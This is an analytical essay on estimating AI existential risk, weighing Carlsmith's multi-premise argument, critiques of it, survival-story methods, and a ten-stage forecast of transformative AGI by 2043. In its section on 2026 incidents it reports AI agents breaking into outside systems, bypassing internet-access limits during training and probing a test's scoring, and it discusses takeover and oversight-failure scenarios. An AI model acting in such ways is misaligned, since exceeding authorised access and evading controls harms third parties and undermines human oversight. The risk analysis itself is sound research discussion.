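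Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do need many things to happen, and that multiplying is then the right method. He thinks the AI argument needs at least three separate claims, which are that advanced AI will arrive by 2070, that alignment is a non-trivial problem, and that people will fail to solve it and die as a result. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons. His three-premise version also came to about 5%, whereas it would have come to 12.5% if he had simply defaulted to 50% for each premise. However, he wrote the three-premise version with his six numbers already in mind.

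### Premises with a common cause

Kokotajlo thinks much of the optimism about Carlsmith's premises depends on the hope that the world will get adequate warning shots. Early failures could help researchers learn how to align stronger systems, lead companies to fix problems before they cause a trillion dollars of damage, and lead governments to act before people lose control. Without useful warnings, all of these safeguards become weaker at once.

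In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) defines a warning shot by its effect on a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, so a failure that changes nobody's mind isn't a warning shot. Carlsmith uses the term for failures that people notice and contain, whether or not they learn anything from them.

Soares's common cause is incompetence. He expects a civilisation that deploys a badly understood system to also ignore the early signs of trouble and mishandle the resulting failure. His main comparison is the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a $10 trillion warning shot about biological risks. He predicted that the pandemic would not end gain-of-function research worldwide, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, even though only a handful of academics wanted that research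 to continue. AI, by contrast, has enormous business interests behind it.

He also doubts that a large warning will come before an AI catastrophe. A system that can do a trillion dollars of damage may be close to one that can kill everyone, so developers could move from the first to the second very quickly. Trillion-dollar failures that people survive would then be rare, and a failure on that scale, once begun, would be much more likely to end in disempowerment.

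Carlsmith finds the comparison with gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but he expects a large AI disaster to have more effect. He imagines a system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before governments stop it by turning off the internet and destroying computers. He thinks this could lead to research bans, and even to countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agrees that such an event might change people's minds, but he thinks events are unlikely to take so specific a course.

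To see how much a common cause could matter, suppose that society is equally likely to be good or bad at correcting its mistakes, and that the premises' probabilities in the two cases average to Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Society corrects well | Society corrects badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 10% | 70% | 40% |
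| All three | 0.8% | 37.8% | 19.3% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 10.4%, but the probability that all three premises hold is actually 19.3%. With Carlsmith's figures for the other premises, the overall estimate rises from 5.1% to 9.5%. Someone who thought society could be either of these two kinds should have answered 78% for high-impact failures and 62% for disempowerment, because each earlier failure is evidence that society corrects badly.

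This is close to a worst case. It assumes a strong common cause and treats Carlsmith's figures as unconditional, though he says he conditioned them on the earlier premises. He also argues that the technical difficulty of alignment has little to do with how competent society is. If the common cause affects only high-impact failures and disempowerment, the total is 6.6%.

The alignment premise is only partly technical, though, because it also requires misaligned systems to look attractive enough to deploy. Soares suspects that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about this requirement. He expects people under pressure to persuade themselves that a system looks good enough. Incompetence therefore has some effect on this premise too, so someone who accepts the rest of the example could reasonably choose a figure between 6.6% and 9.5%.

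Carlsmith partly accepted the criticism. He told Soares that he had been thinking about revising the disempowerment premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment might be more closely connected than his 40% implied. He would have had to raise the premise to about 78% to reach his later estimate of 10% by changing it alone.

Carlsmith also thinks that if a common cause would make several premises true together, a good argument should make that cause a premise. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, Silver should have estimated the probability that he was, while allowing that Trump might win even if he wasn't. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates are a sudden and concentrated jump in capabilities, general incompetence, and Yudkowsky being right about most things. He also sketched an argument with only two questions, which are whether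 AGI will arrive by 2070 and how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what would follow. If a reader gives AGI by 2070 a 65% chance, and gives Yudkowsky and his colleagues a 10% chance of being right that the risk of doom would then be 90%, this view alone contributes 5.9% to the reader's estimate of the total risk.

### What the reviewers' correlations can show

The reviewers' answers seem to support the idea of a common cause, since 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises are positive. These correlations use the logit of each probability, which is the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 0.1% becomes −6.9, so very high and very low answers count for much more than they would as percentages.

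The author left out Anonymous 2. Soares had combined several premises, so the author had to guess at his separate answers by splitting each combined figure equally. One 95% became about 97.5% each for incentives and alignment, and the other became about 98.3% each for the last three premises. Soares's figures for five of the six premises are very high partly because of this split. Soares's own six figures would not have worked, since two of them are 100%, which has an infinite logit.

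If each correlation were an independent coin toss, the chance of 13 or more positive results would be about 0.4%. But they aren't independent, because the same few people answered every question and each premise appears in five of the pairs.

The pattern is fragile, as the pair of premises most relevant to warning shots shows. By the same method, the correlation between the eleven reviewers' answers on high-impact failures and on disempowerment is 0.53. It falls to 0.14 without Thorstad and Soares, then rises to 0.68 without Anonymous 1 as well, who answered 10% and 90%. A correlation that changes this much when one reviewer is removed can't show how strongly the premises depend on each other.

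Even a large sample with a stable correlation would not show that anyone had conditioned badly. Suppose two engineers disagree about a factory's workmanship. One gives each of two parts a 99% chance of working, and the other gives each 60%. Their answers for the two parts are correlated, but each engineer may be right to multiply the two probabilities, because neither would learn anything about the workmanship from seeing the first part work. Conversely, if every reviewer had set the disempowerment premise 20 percentage points too low, all their products would be too low, but this shared mistake need not produce any correlation.

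Checking whether a reviewer conditioned properly would require asking them for more probabilities, such as how likely disempowerment would be given a trillion-dollar failure, and how likely it would be given only that APS systems exist. The questionnaire didn't ask for such comparisons.

### Catastrophe when a premise is false

Carlsmith's product is only a lower bound, as he and the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI safety, both point out.

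Besides systems that people build out of curiosity, he gave Soares two examples of what the premises might miss. Someone might unintentionally deploy a misaligned system even though it didn't look attractive, or people might get alignment wrong even though it was easy. Lifland also objected that the premises leave out the deployment of unattractive systems, and Soares said this accounted for most of the extra risk he had in mind.

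Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher who later wrote his own critique of the six premises, added a reason why easy alignment might not be enough. Making a system safe might cost only slightly more, but companies that paid for it could gradually lose to companies that didn't. Two of his other examples, a dictatorship that uses obedient AI and a future in which people permanently adopt bad values, fall outside Carlsmith's estimate because the AI isn't seeking power for itself.

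Carlsmith replied that most of his premises are hard to avoid. Any catastrophe of this kind would involve enormous damage and human disempowerment, and the systems that caused it would almost certainly be APS systems. Only the incentives and alignment premises could easily be false in such a catastrophe, and he didn't think those cases accounted for anything close to half of the total risk.

He gives a 13% probability that APS systems are feasible but incentives to build them are weak, and about 31% that incentives are strong but alignment isn't especially difficult. The missed routes to catastrophe must fall mainly within these two cases, which together have a probability of about 44%. To add five percentage points and double his estimate, the probability of catastrophe in these cases would have to be about 11%. His other figures imply a probability of 25% if his first three premises are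 true.

So doubling the estimate would require the apparently safer cases to be almost half as dangerous as the ones Carlsmith worries about most. That seems too high, since the safer cases include worlds where developers can align systems without much extra effort. Adding the one or two percentage points he suggested requires only a 2% to 5% risk in those cases, which is much easier to believe, since careless developers or a badly managed laboratory could create that much risk.

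Lifland's larger addition of five to ten points does not contradict this, because it also includes misuse.

### Survival may need several conditions too

Soares said that Carlsmith's positive restatement didn't answer his criticism. In the restated version, humanity survives if any one of several things goes well, so someone who gives each a middling probability will again find survival very likely. Carlsmith said the restatement was mainly meant to correct for people's reluctance to agree with alarming claims. It could do that, but it kept the same logical structure.

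Soares wanted to see an argument in which survival needs several things at once. For example, he suggested that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and deal with it competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not Soares's own figures, and conclude that humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving until 2070.

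Carlsmith found the example helpful but pointed out that the conditions aren't necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre group of researchers might solve the problem if it is easy. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and 30% likely when at least one is missing, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

The example can still cast doubt on Carlsmith's estimate. Anyone who accepts the three illustrative figures and also gives humanity a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe must think the chance of avoiding it is about 94% when at least one condition is missing. That view is coherent, but it implies that the conditions are not very important. Someone who thinks they are important should either assign the conditions higher probabilities or accept a higher risk of catastrophe.

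In a related criticism, Lifland argues that people thinking about AI should ask how the world could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not only whether a particular system will cause one. One such state might combine an agreement to slow AI development, safer AI systems that watch for dangerous ones, and much more alignment research. He compares the problem to a strategy board game, where players look for positions from which they can expect to win.

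One reason for his high estimates is the number of developers, which makes such a state harder to reach. If 20 organisations each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that leads to disaster, the chance that none does is 36%.

Carlsmith agreed that the world needs to reach a state where nobody deploys such a system, and that he could have emphasised this more. But he thought Lifland's broader approach would take in too much, because to estimate the chance of a really good future he would also have to consider misuse of obedient AI, disappointing but not disastrous outcomes, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that the other dangers were outside the report's scope, but said that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

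Larsen later made the same general criticism. He pointed out that a good outcome doesn't follow just because one of Carlsmith's premises is false, and he preferred a diagram in which both success and disaster can require several steps. This approach is a good way to think about the future as a whole, but it is a weaker objection to the 5% estimate, because Carlsmith never claimed a 95% chance that things would go well.

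### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) give a more systematic account of four ways humanity might survive, and name a difficulty with each.

| Survival story | What prevents destruction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Developers are investing huge amounts of money and talent, and AI can help to improve AI |
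| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the necessary research | Every country has a reason to continue, and the ban has to last |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Humans and AI may compete for resources, and humans plan to control the systems |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Ever more powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards |

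Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of these four protections fails, given that the previous ones have failed. They think people who dismiss the risk therefore have to explain which protection will work and why.

But any one of the four protections is enough for survival, so destruction again requires several things to happen together: all four protections must fail. This isn't the kind of argument Soares asked for. If each protection has a 50% chance of working, the risk is about 6%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in the survival stories to rule out significant risk. Yet giving each one a 68% chance doesn't seem especially confident, and it lowers the risk to only about 1%. Soares fears that long arguments make risk look small in exactly this way.

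Protections can also fail from a common cause. Rivalry between countries, for example, could both prevent a ban and lead them to neglect oversight. If a ban has already failed because of such rivalry, oversight is less likely to work, and the risk is higher than someone would estimate by judging the protections separately.

The list could also make the risk look too high by leaving out ways to survive. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025), a reply to the journal version of the paper, gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, where aligned ones restrain the others. This doesn't fit neatly under oversight, because humans wouldn't be the ones overseeing the dangerous systems. If a fifth protection had a 30% chance of working after the other four failed, it would reduce the estimated risk by 30%.

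Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add this possibility, but they doubt that it is clearly safer than a world with one dominant system. Aligned systems might bargain with misaligned ones and secure a share of the world's resources for humanity. But the aligned systems might be less capable, or the misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity despite them.

Dung concludes that multiplying the failure probabilities of the listed survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, while multiplying premises as Carlsmith does gives a lower bound. Dung recommends that researchers combine the two methods. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their survival-story method gives an upper bound but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be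 odd for the friend to stay away for some other reason.

The comparison is a little too favourable to their list, because people know from experience the common reasons for missing a party, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

A reader also can't assume that the right answer lies between Carlsmith's 5% and Cappelen and colleagues' result, because the two estimates are about different events. Carlsmith stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. They also don't count a future in which AI has political control but people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives, whereas Carlsmith could count it as a catastrophe if the loss of control is permanent. And either bound can be wrong if the probabilities used to calculate it are wrong.

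### How a list of conditions can inflate risk

If a person gives 50% to each of Carlsmith's six premises, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. But if the same person lists six conditions that humanity must meet to survive and gives each of those 50%, the probability of survival is 1.6%, and the probability of catastrophe is 98.4%.

Soares recognises this and recommends making both kinds of list, then reconciling them. In the example, the two estimates leave about 97% of the probability unaccounted for, so the person knows that something is wrong. Perhaps the conditions for survival were helpful but not necessary, or the premises for catastrophe were much more likely than they seemed.

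Soares also thinks that survival requires several things to go right, and that Carlsmith has therefore chosen the wrong structure. His view fits a world where a small mistake by any one developer can destroy humanity, because survival then requires nearly everyone to succeed. But if people usually have time to notice mistakes and recover, an AI has to get past many separate obstacles before it can take over, which fits Carlsmith's structure better. How well people respond to early failures is important evidence about which structure is closer to the truth.

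### The incidents of 2026

By 2026 there were some real failures to examine. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

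OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, it said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

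These responses are some evidence against Soares's prediction that a warning shot probably wouldn't slow AI research even slightly. Companies competing for customers delayed valuable work because of failures that had done far less than a trillion dollars of damage. The failures also make it harder to doubt that small warnings will come.

But OpenAI restarted its largest run within weeks, and less than a month later another agent broke its limits despite whatever the company had changed by then. The main political response in the United States was an agreement between the White House and six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The agreement is voluntary and legally unenforceable, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026). This response is much weaker than the bans and international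 coordination Carlsmith imagined after a disaster, although what prompted it was also much smaller.

It is also unclear how much these agents resembled the systems in Carlsmith's argument. METR concluded that the ones that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. They gained unauthorized access because it was useful for another purpose, which fits the basic idea of instrumental convergence. But doing this during a test is very different from trying to take permanent control from humanity.

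Nobody yet knows whether the companies will fix the underlying problem or only the failures they can see, or whether they would pause again if a rival were about to overtake them. Less cautious developers may not pause at all. The incidents also can't show whether a much more capable system would give a warning that people could survive, the point on which Soares and Carlsmith disagree most. A reader encouraged by the pauses might lower Carlsmith's disempowerment premise from 40% to 30%, which would reduce his original estimate to 3.9%. A reader more concerned by how soon the next failure came might raise it to 50%, which would give 6.4%.

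## The ten-stage estimate of transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for the AI Worldviews Contest, which Open Philanthropy held in 2023 to attract arguments that might change its views on advanced AI. One of the contest's questions was how likely somebody was to develop AGI by the start of 2043.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's answer of 0.4% depends heavily on the contest's definition of AGI, which was roughly AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about the cost of a human or less. They call this transformative AGI because people also use "AGI" for much weaker systems. An AI that outperformed every human but cost thousands of dollars an hour would not qualify. Neither would a cheap AI that excelled at law and mathematics but could not learn to repair a boiler.

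In this estimate, AGI counts as transformative only if it can do most human work for less than $25 an hour. That work includes cooking, building and nursing, so the forecast depends on robots as well as software.

The low estimate is therefore compatible with high expectations for AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect stunning advances by 2043 and think transformative AGI is substantially more likely after that date. Sanders has said they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled the size of the world economy. He also thinks the public is completely unprepared for what is coming.

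### The authors and their forecasting records

Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics and was directing AI products at the pharmaceutical company GSK when the paper came out. Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics from Stanford, where he studied technologies that might outperform silicon transistors. He later consulted for semiconductor companies. By 2023 he was a research engineer at OpenAI, though the estimate is not OpenAI's.

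Sanders reports winning prizes in several forecasting competitions, including one on technology in which he came 15th out of about 10,000 people. Allyn-Feuer reports predicting in 2016 that cars able to drive without human help in at least some areas would not be on the market or close to it by 2021, although several carmakers said they would be.

They chose these examples themselves, and Allyn-Feuer says that some of his other predictions turned out less well. His prediction about cars was also closer to being wrong than he suggests. The carmakers were wrong about their schedule, but Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020.

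### The ten probabilities

| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI that learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth of chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
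| No derailment by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The first two stages are about software and multiply to 24%, the next three are about hardware and multiply to 4.4%, and the last five are about society and multiply to 38%. The hardware stages lower the estimate most. Even if both software stages were certain, the result would be about 1.7%.

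### Algorithms: 60%

Sanders explained that the first stage requires algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power, so an algorithm that would work only on an impossibly large computer doesn't count.

The main argument for doubt is that 20 years is a short time. Easier problems than AGI have taken longer, and AI scientists have often been overconfident about how quickly their field would advance. In 2023 Sanders thought it was clear that the necessary algorithms and data did not yet exist. But he also said that AI able to do AI research more cheaply than humans could speed up progress enormously, and that GPT-4 was already making him a more productive programmer.

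AI has improved a great deal since then. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best AI score on its hardest tier was about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming vary widely. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI makes coding about twice as fast. He treats 4% as roughly the lowest plausible speedup, based on a study by METR. METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average speedup of four times.

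Research requires more than coding. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful attempts even on OpenAI's own well-defined tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

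None of these systems can do nearly all valuable tasks, so they don't meet the definition. But they make it much more plausible that somebody will find the remaining algorithms in the next 16 years, especially with AI's help. A reader could reasonably raise the probability of this stage to 80% or 90%, which would increase the final estimate to between 0.5% and 0.6%.

### Learning faster than humans: 40%

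A person needs about 20 years to grow up and often several more to learn a profession. If an AGI had to gain the same experience at the same speed, an algorithm invented in 2030 would not produce a trained worker until about 2050. Developers could then copy that worker as often as they liked, but the first one would arrive after 2043.

Developers can shorten the process by having many copies of a system practise at once and combine what they learn, although this helps less when each lesson depends on the one before. They can also train a system in a simulation that runs faster than the real world, if the simulation is accurate enough.

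Language models already learn from text much faster than people do. A person who read 250 words a minute without sleeping would need more than 70,000 years to read ten trillion words, and companies train large models on about that much text in months. But the models need far more examples than a person does. This matters little when the examples are already on the internet, and much more for a job like managing a factory, where nobody has written down most of the relevant experience and each decision may take months to show results.

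A better test is how quickly AI can learn something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems into new interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions that September.

That is remarkable progress in six months and evidence against the view that AI will have to learn as slowly as a child. But the environments are small and give quick feedback, while the definition also covers work where feedback is slow, expensive or dangerous to get. The result supports a probability well above 40%, but it is weaker evidence than the progress in mathematics and programming, which supports a higher figure for algorithms.

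### Running costs below $25 an hour: 16%

Companies pay once to train a model and again each time they run it. Running a model is called inference. The third stage is the probability that, if AI can learn the work, enough computing power for inference to replace one human worker will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043.

The answer depends on how much computation the AI needs and how cheap computation becomes. The human brain is a rough guide to how much the AI needs, because it is the only known system that can learn nearly all human work. In the 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at less than 10%.

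Those figures differ by a factor of a million. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it costs $2.50 an hour to rent and software uses it perfectly, the price of replacing one worker is as follows.

| Operations per second | Chips | Cost per hour | Fall in cost to reach $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.50 | none |
| 10^17 | 100 | $250 | 10 times |
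| 10^19 | 10,000 | $25,000 | 1,000 times |
| 10^21 | 1,000,000 | $2.5 million | 100,000 times |

An artificial worker would already have been cheap enough in 2023 at the top of the table, but at the bottom a single one would use about 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station.

If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it will grow by a factor of 256 over 20 years. That is enough if an AGI needs no more than about 2.5 × 10^18 operations a second. A probability as low as 16% makes sense only if the requirement is likely to be higher than that, or if chips improve more slowly.

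Sanders studied one reason they might. Lowering the voltage of transistors used to be one of the main ways to save energy. But at room temperature, a transistor's control voltage has to change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current through it tenfold, which makes it hard to lower the voltage further without letting current leak through transistors that are meant to be off. He spent years on alternatives such as magnetic and photonic computing. Physics also sets a much lower minimum for the energy needed to erase a bit of information, but Sanders thinks that limit matters less than people often suppose.

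Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 16% already includes optimism about chips. They assume that a world on track to transformative AGI will have chips that are very cheap and efficient by 2023 standards, and they would expect less improvement without that assumption.

Since 2023, the price of using language models has fallen much faster than the price of chips. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Epoch AI (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. Better software and smaller models that match older, larger ones account for much of the decline.

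The cost of finishing a piece of work hasn't fallen as consistently as token prices, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and agents may make many attempts. Companies can therefore spend more on each of the harder jobs they give to AI even as token prices fall. If the price of a token falls to a tenth of what it was but an agent uses 30 times as many tokens, the job costs three times as much.

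The definition is about the cost of work, so the price of a completed task is better evidence than the price of a token. For some tasks that price is already very low. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an older test, at 52 cents each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. At $25 an hour, 52 cents buys about 75 seconds of human work, and many people would need longer than that to solve a puzzle.

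Longer jobs also require somebody to check the result. Suppose an agent uses $20 of computing power on a programming task that would take a person eight hours, and an engineer who earns $80 an hour spends an hour correcting the result. The total is $100, compared with $200 for eight hours of human work at the paper's rate of $25 an hour. But if the correction takes three hours, the total is $260 and the agent no longer saves money. In both cases most of the cost comes from correcting the agent's mistakes, and cheaper chips alone would not remove it.

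So AI meets the price condition for some tasks but not the requirement that it do nearly all of them. The tasks it can't yet do might need far more computation, particularly if a robot has to interpret video and control its hands in real time. Still, language models do a wide range of skilled office work using far less than $2.5 million an hour of computing power. Anyone who expects AGI to develop from such models should give this stage a probability well above 16%. At 50%, with the other nine figures unchanged, the final estimate would be 1.2%.

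### Robots: 60%

Sanders thinks even a human-level AGI could not do most physical jobs with the robots available in 2023. Human bodies repair themselves, need little maintenance, last for decades and have excellent senses, all on very little energy.

His evidence is that companies rarely use remote-controlled robots. Plenty of people would gladly operate a robot for $1 an hour, he says, and they are as intelligent as any AGI needs to be for ordinary work. If robots were good enough to clean hotel rooms, hotels in rich countries could already hire those people to control them.

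This is a clever way to separate the quality of robots from the intelligence of whatever controls them, but it probably makes the robots look somewhat worse than they are. A remote operator sees a delayed picture and usually can't feel what the robot is touching, whereas an AI could run on the robot itself and use all its sensors directly. A hotel also has to recover the cost of the operator and the internet connection, as well as the robot.

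Companies have since started trying something similar in homes. In October 2025, the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid household robot, and planned to have remote workers guide it through chores it could not do alone. Over three years of full-time use, the purchase price comes to a little over $3 an hour, which is within the paper's limit even with substantial spending on repairs.

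Robots' prices have fallen faster than their usefulness has grown. A cheap robot doesn't meet the definition if it can't do the job, and one that needs human help with household chores is a long way from replacing plumbers or nurses. There is less reason to revise this 60% than the three figures before it.

### Chips and power: 46%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI that can do most human work, so one artificial worker at $25 an hour would not be enough. The fifth stage therefore requires the world to make a huge number of chips and the electricity to run them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue at length that any transformative AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor transistors, whose factories are extremely expensive and slow to build.

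The total electricity needed depends on how much power each artificial worker uses, which is uncertain and also affects the running cost. If each uses one kilowatt, a billion of them need a thousand gigawatts, nearly a third of the world's average electricity consumption. If each uses ten kilowatts, they need about three times as much electricity as the world now consumes.

The 46% is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded, so people would already know that the chips will be enormously valuable. Without that condition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would give a substantially lower figure.

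The estimate doesn't assume that a finished transformative AGI would do the building, because that AGI can't exist until the chips do. A comment defending it in the discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* says the estimate is meant to account for the AI that would come first, such as better specialised systems or human-level AGI that is still expensive. The commenter thinks experience with these systems makes an enormous jump in construction speed unlikely.

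Investment has grown. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* Nvidia's sales to data centres reached $89 billion in one quarter, Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026).

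Total capacity is still small compared with what the forecast requires. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest operating data center at about 946 megawatts. If each artificial worker used a kilowatt, that site could run fewer than a million of them, and a billion would require more than a thousand such sites.

Spending also can't keep growing at the present rate for long. Another five years at 77% would bring the four companies' annual investment to about $12.6 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's current annual output. It could get that high only if AI had already made the economy much larger or investors expected it to do so very soon. The companies have shown that they will spend enormous sums before transformative AGI exists, which was less obvious in 2023. This makes a figure somewhat above 46% reasonable, but it doesn't show that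 factories and power stations can expand as fast as spending.

### The five possible derailments

The last five stages estimate the chances of avoiding derailments, which are delays long enough to prevent transformative AGI by 2043. The 70% for war is therefore the chance that war doesn't cause such a delay, and it includes wars that cause shorter ones. Sanders has stressed that a war between China and Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, would not make AGI by 2043 impossible. The industry might recover from a war in 2028 but would probably not have time to recover from one in 2041.

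A war could even speed up AI if governments responded by spending heavily on it. In a discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one participant suggested a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The chance would be somewhat higher for a war before 2030 and almost zero for one that began in 2041.

Like the estimate for chips, these probabilities assume that the world is otherwise on track to transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect such a world to have a higher risk of regulation, war and engineered pandemics, but a lower risk of natural pandemics.

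**Regulation (70%).** Governments have so far done little to delay AI. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In the United States, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026), and the White House agreement with AI companies is voluntary. These decisions make regulation less likely to delay AI in the next few years, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, when governments will have changed and AI could be putting far more people out of work.

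**AI-caused delay (90%).** The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they have almost no effect on the chance of meeting a deadline 16 years away. OpenAI's broader pause in September has no fixed end, since the company said it would resume training only when confident in its new safeguards. Such pauses would derail transformative AGI in the paper's sense only if they lasted for years or became common across the industry. The incidents that led to them make that easier to imagine, and 90% may now be a little high.

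**War (70%).** This stage and regulation have the lowest probabilities of the five. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Talks may reduce the chance that competition over AI leads to war, but as the world buys more chips, it also depends more on Taiwan's factories.

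**Pandemics (90%).** In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources, but judged that it had not reached the level of concern for novel chemical or biological weapons. This supports the view that the danger of an engineered pandemic rises as AI improves. It is weak evidence on whether a pandemic would delay AI for years, and Covid-19 caused no such delay.

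**Depression (95%).** An economic depression could cut off the money for data centres and chip factories. The investment boom increases this risk in one way, because investors who lose heavily on AI may be unwilling to fund it again for a long time. A 5% chance of a depression that severe and badly timed still seems reasonable.

By October 2026, about a sixth of the period between the paper and its deadline had passed without a derailment. If the total risk were spread evenly over the years, the chance of avoiding one for the rest of the period would be about 45%, up from 38%. That change alone would raise the final estimate only from 0.40% to 0.47%. The adjustment should probably be even smaller, because several of the risks increase as transformative AGI gets closer and late delays leave less time to recover.

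### How hard is it to reach 3%?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predict that readers who put in their own probabilities will struggle to get above 10% without using figures that feel unreasonably high. They consider even 3% unlikely.

The ten stages would need a geometric average of about 70% to give 3%, or 79% to give 10%. Their average in the paper is 58%. Reaching either total is harder than these averages suggest for someone who accepts the paper's five derailment estimates, because three of them are already 90% or higher and have little room to rise. If the combined probability of the derailment stages stays at 38%, the first five stages must average 60% to produce 3%, and 77% to produce 10%. They average 40% in the paper.

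A reader impressed by the progress since 2023 might put algorithms at 90%, fast learning at 80% and running costs at 40%. With the paper's other seven figures unchanged, the estimate comes to 3.0%.

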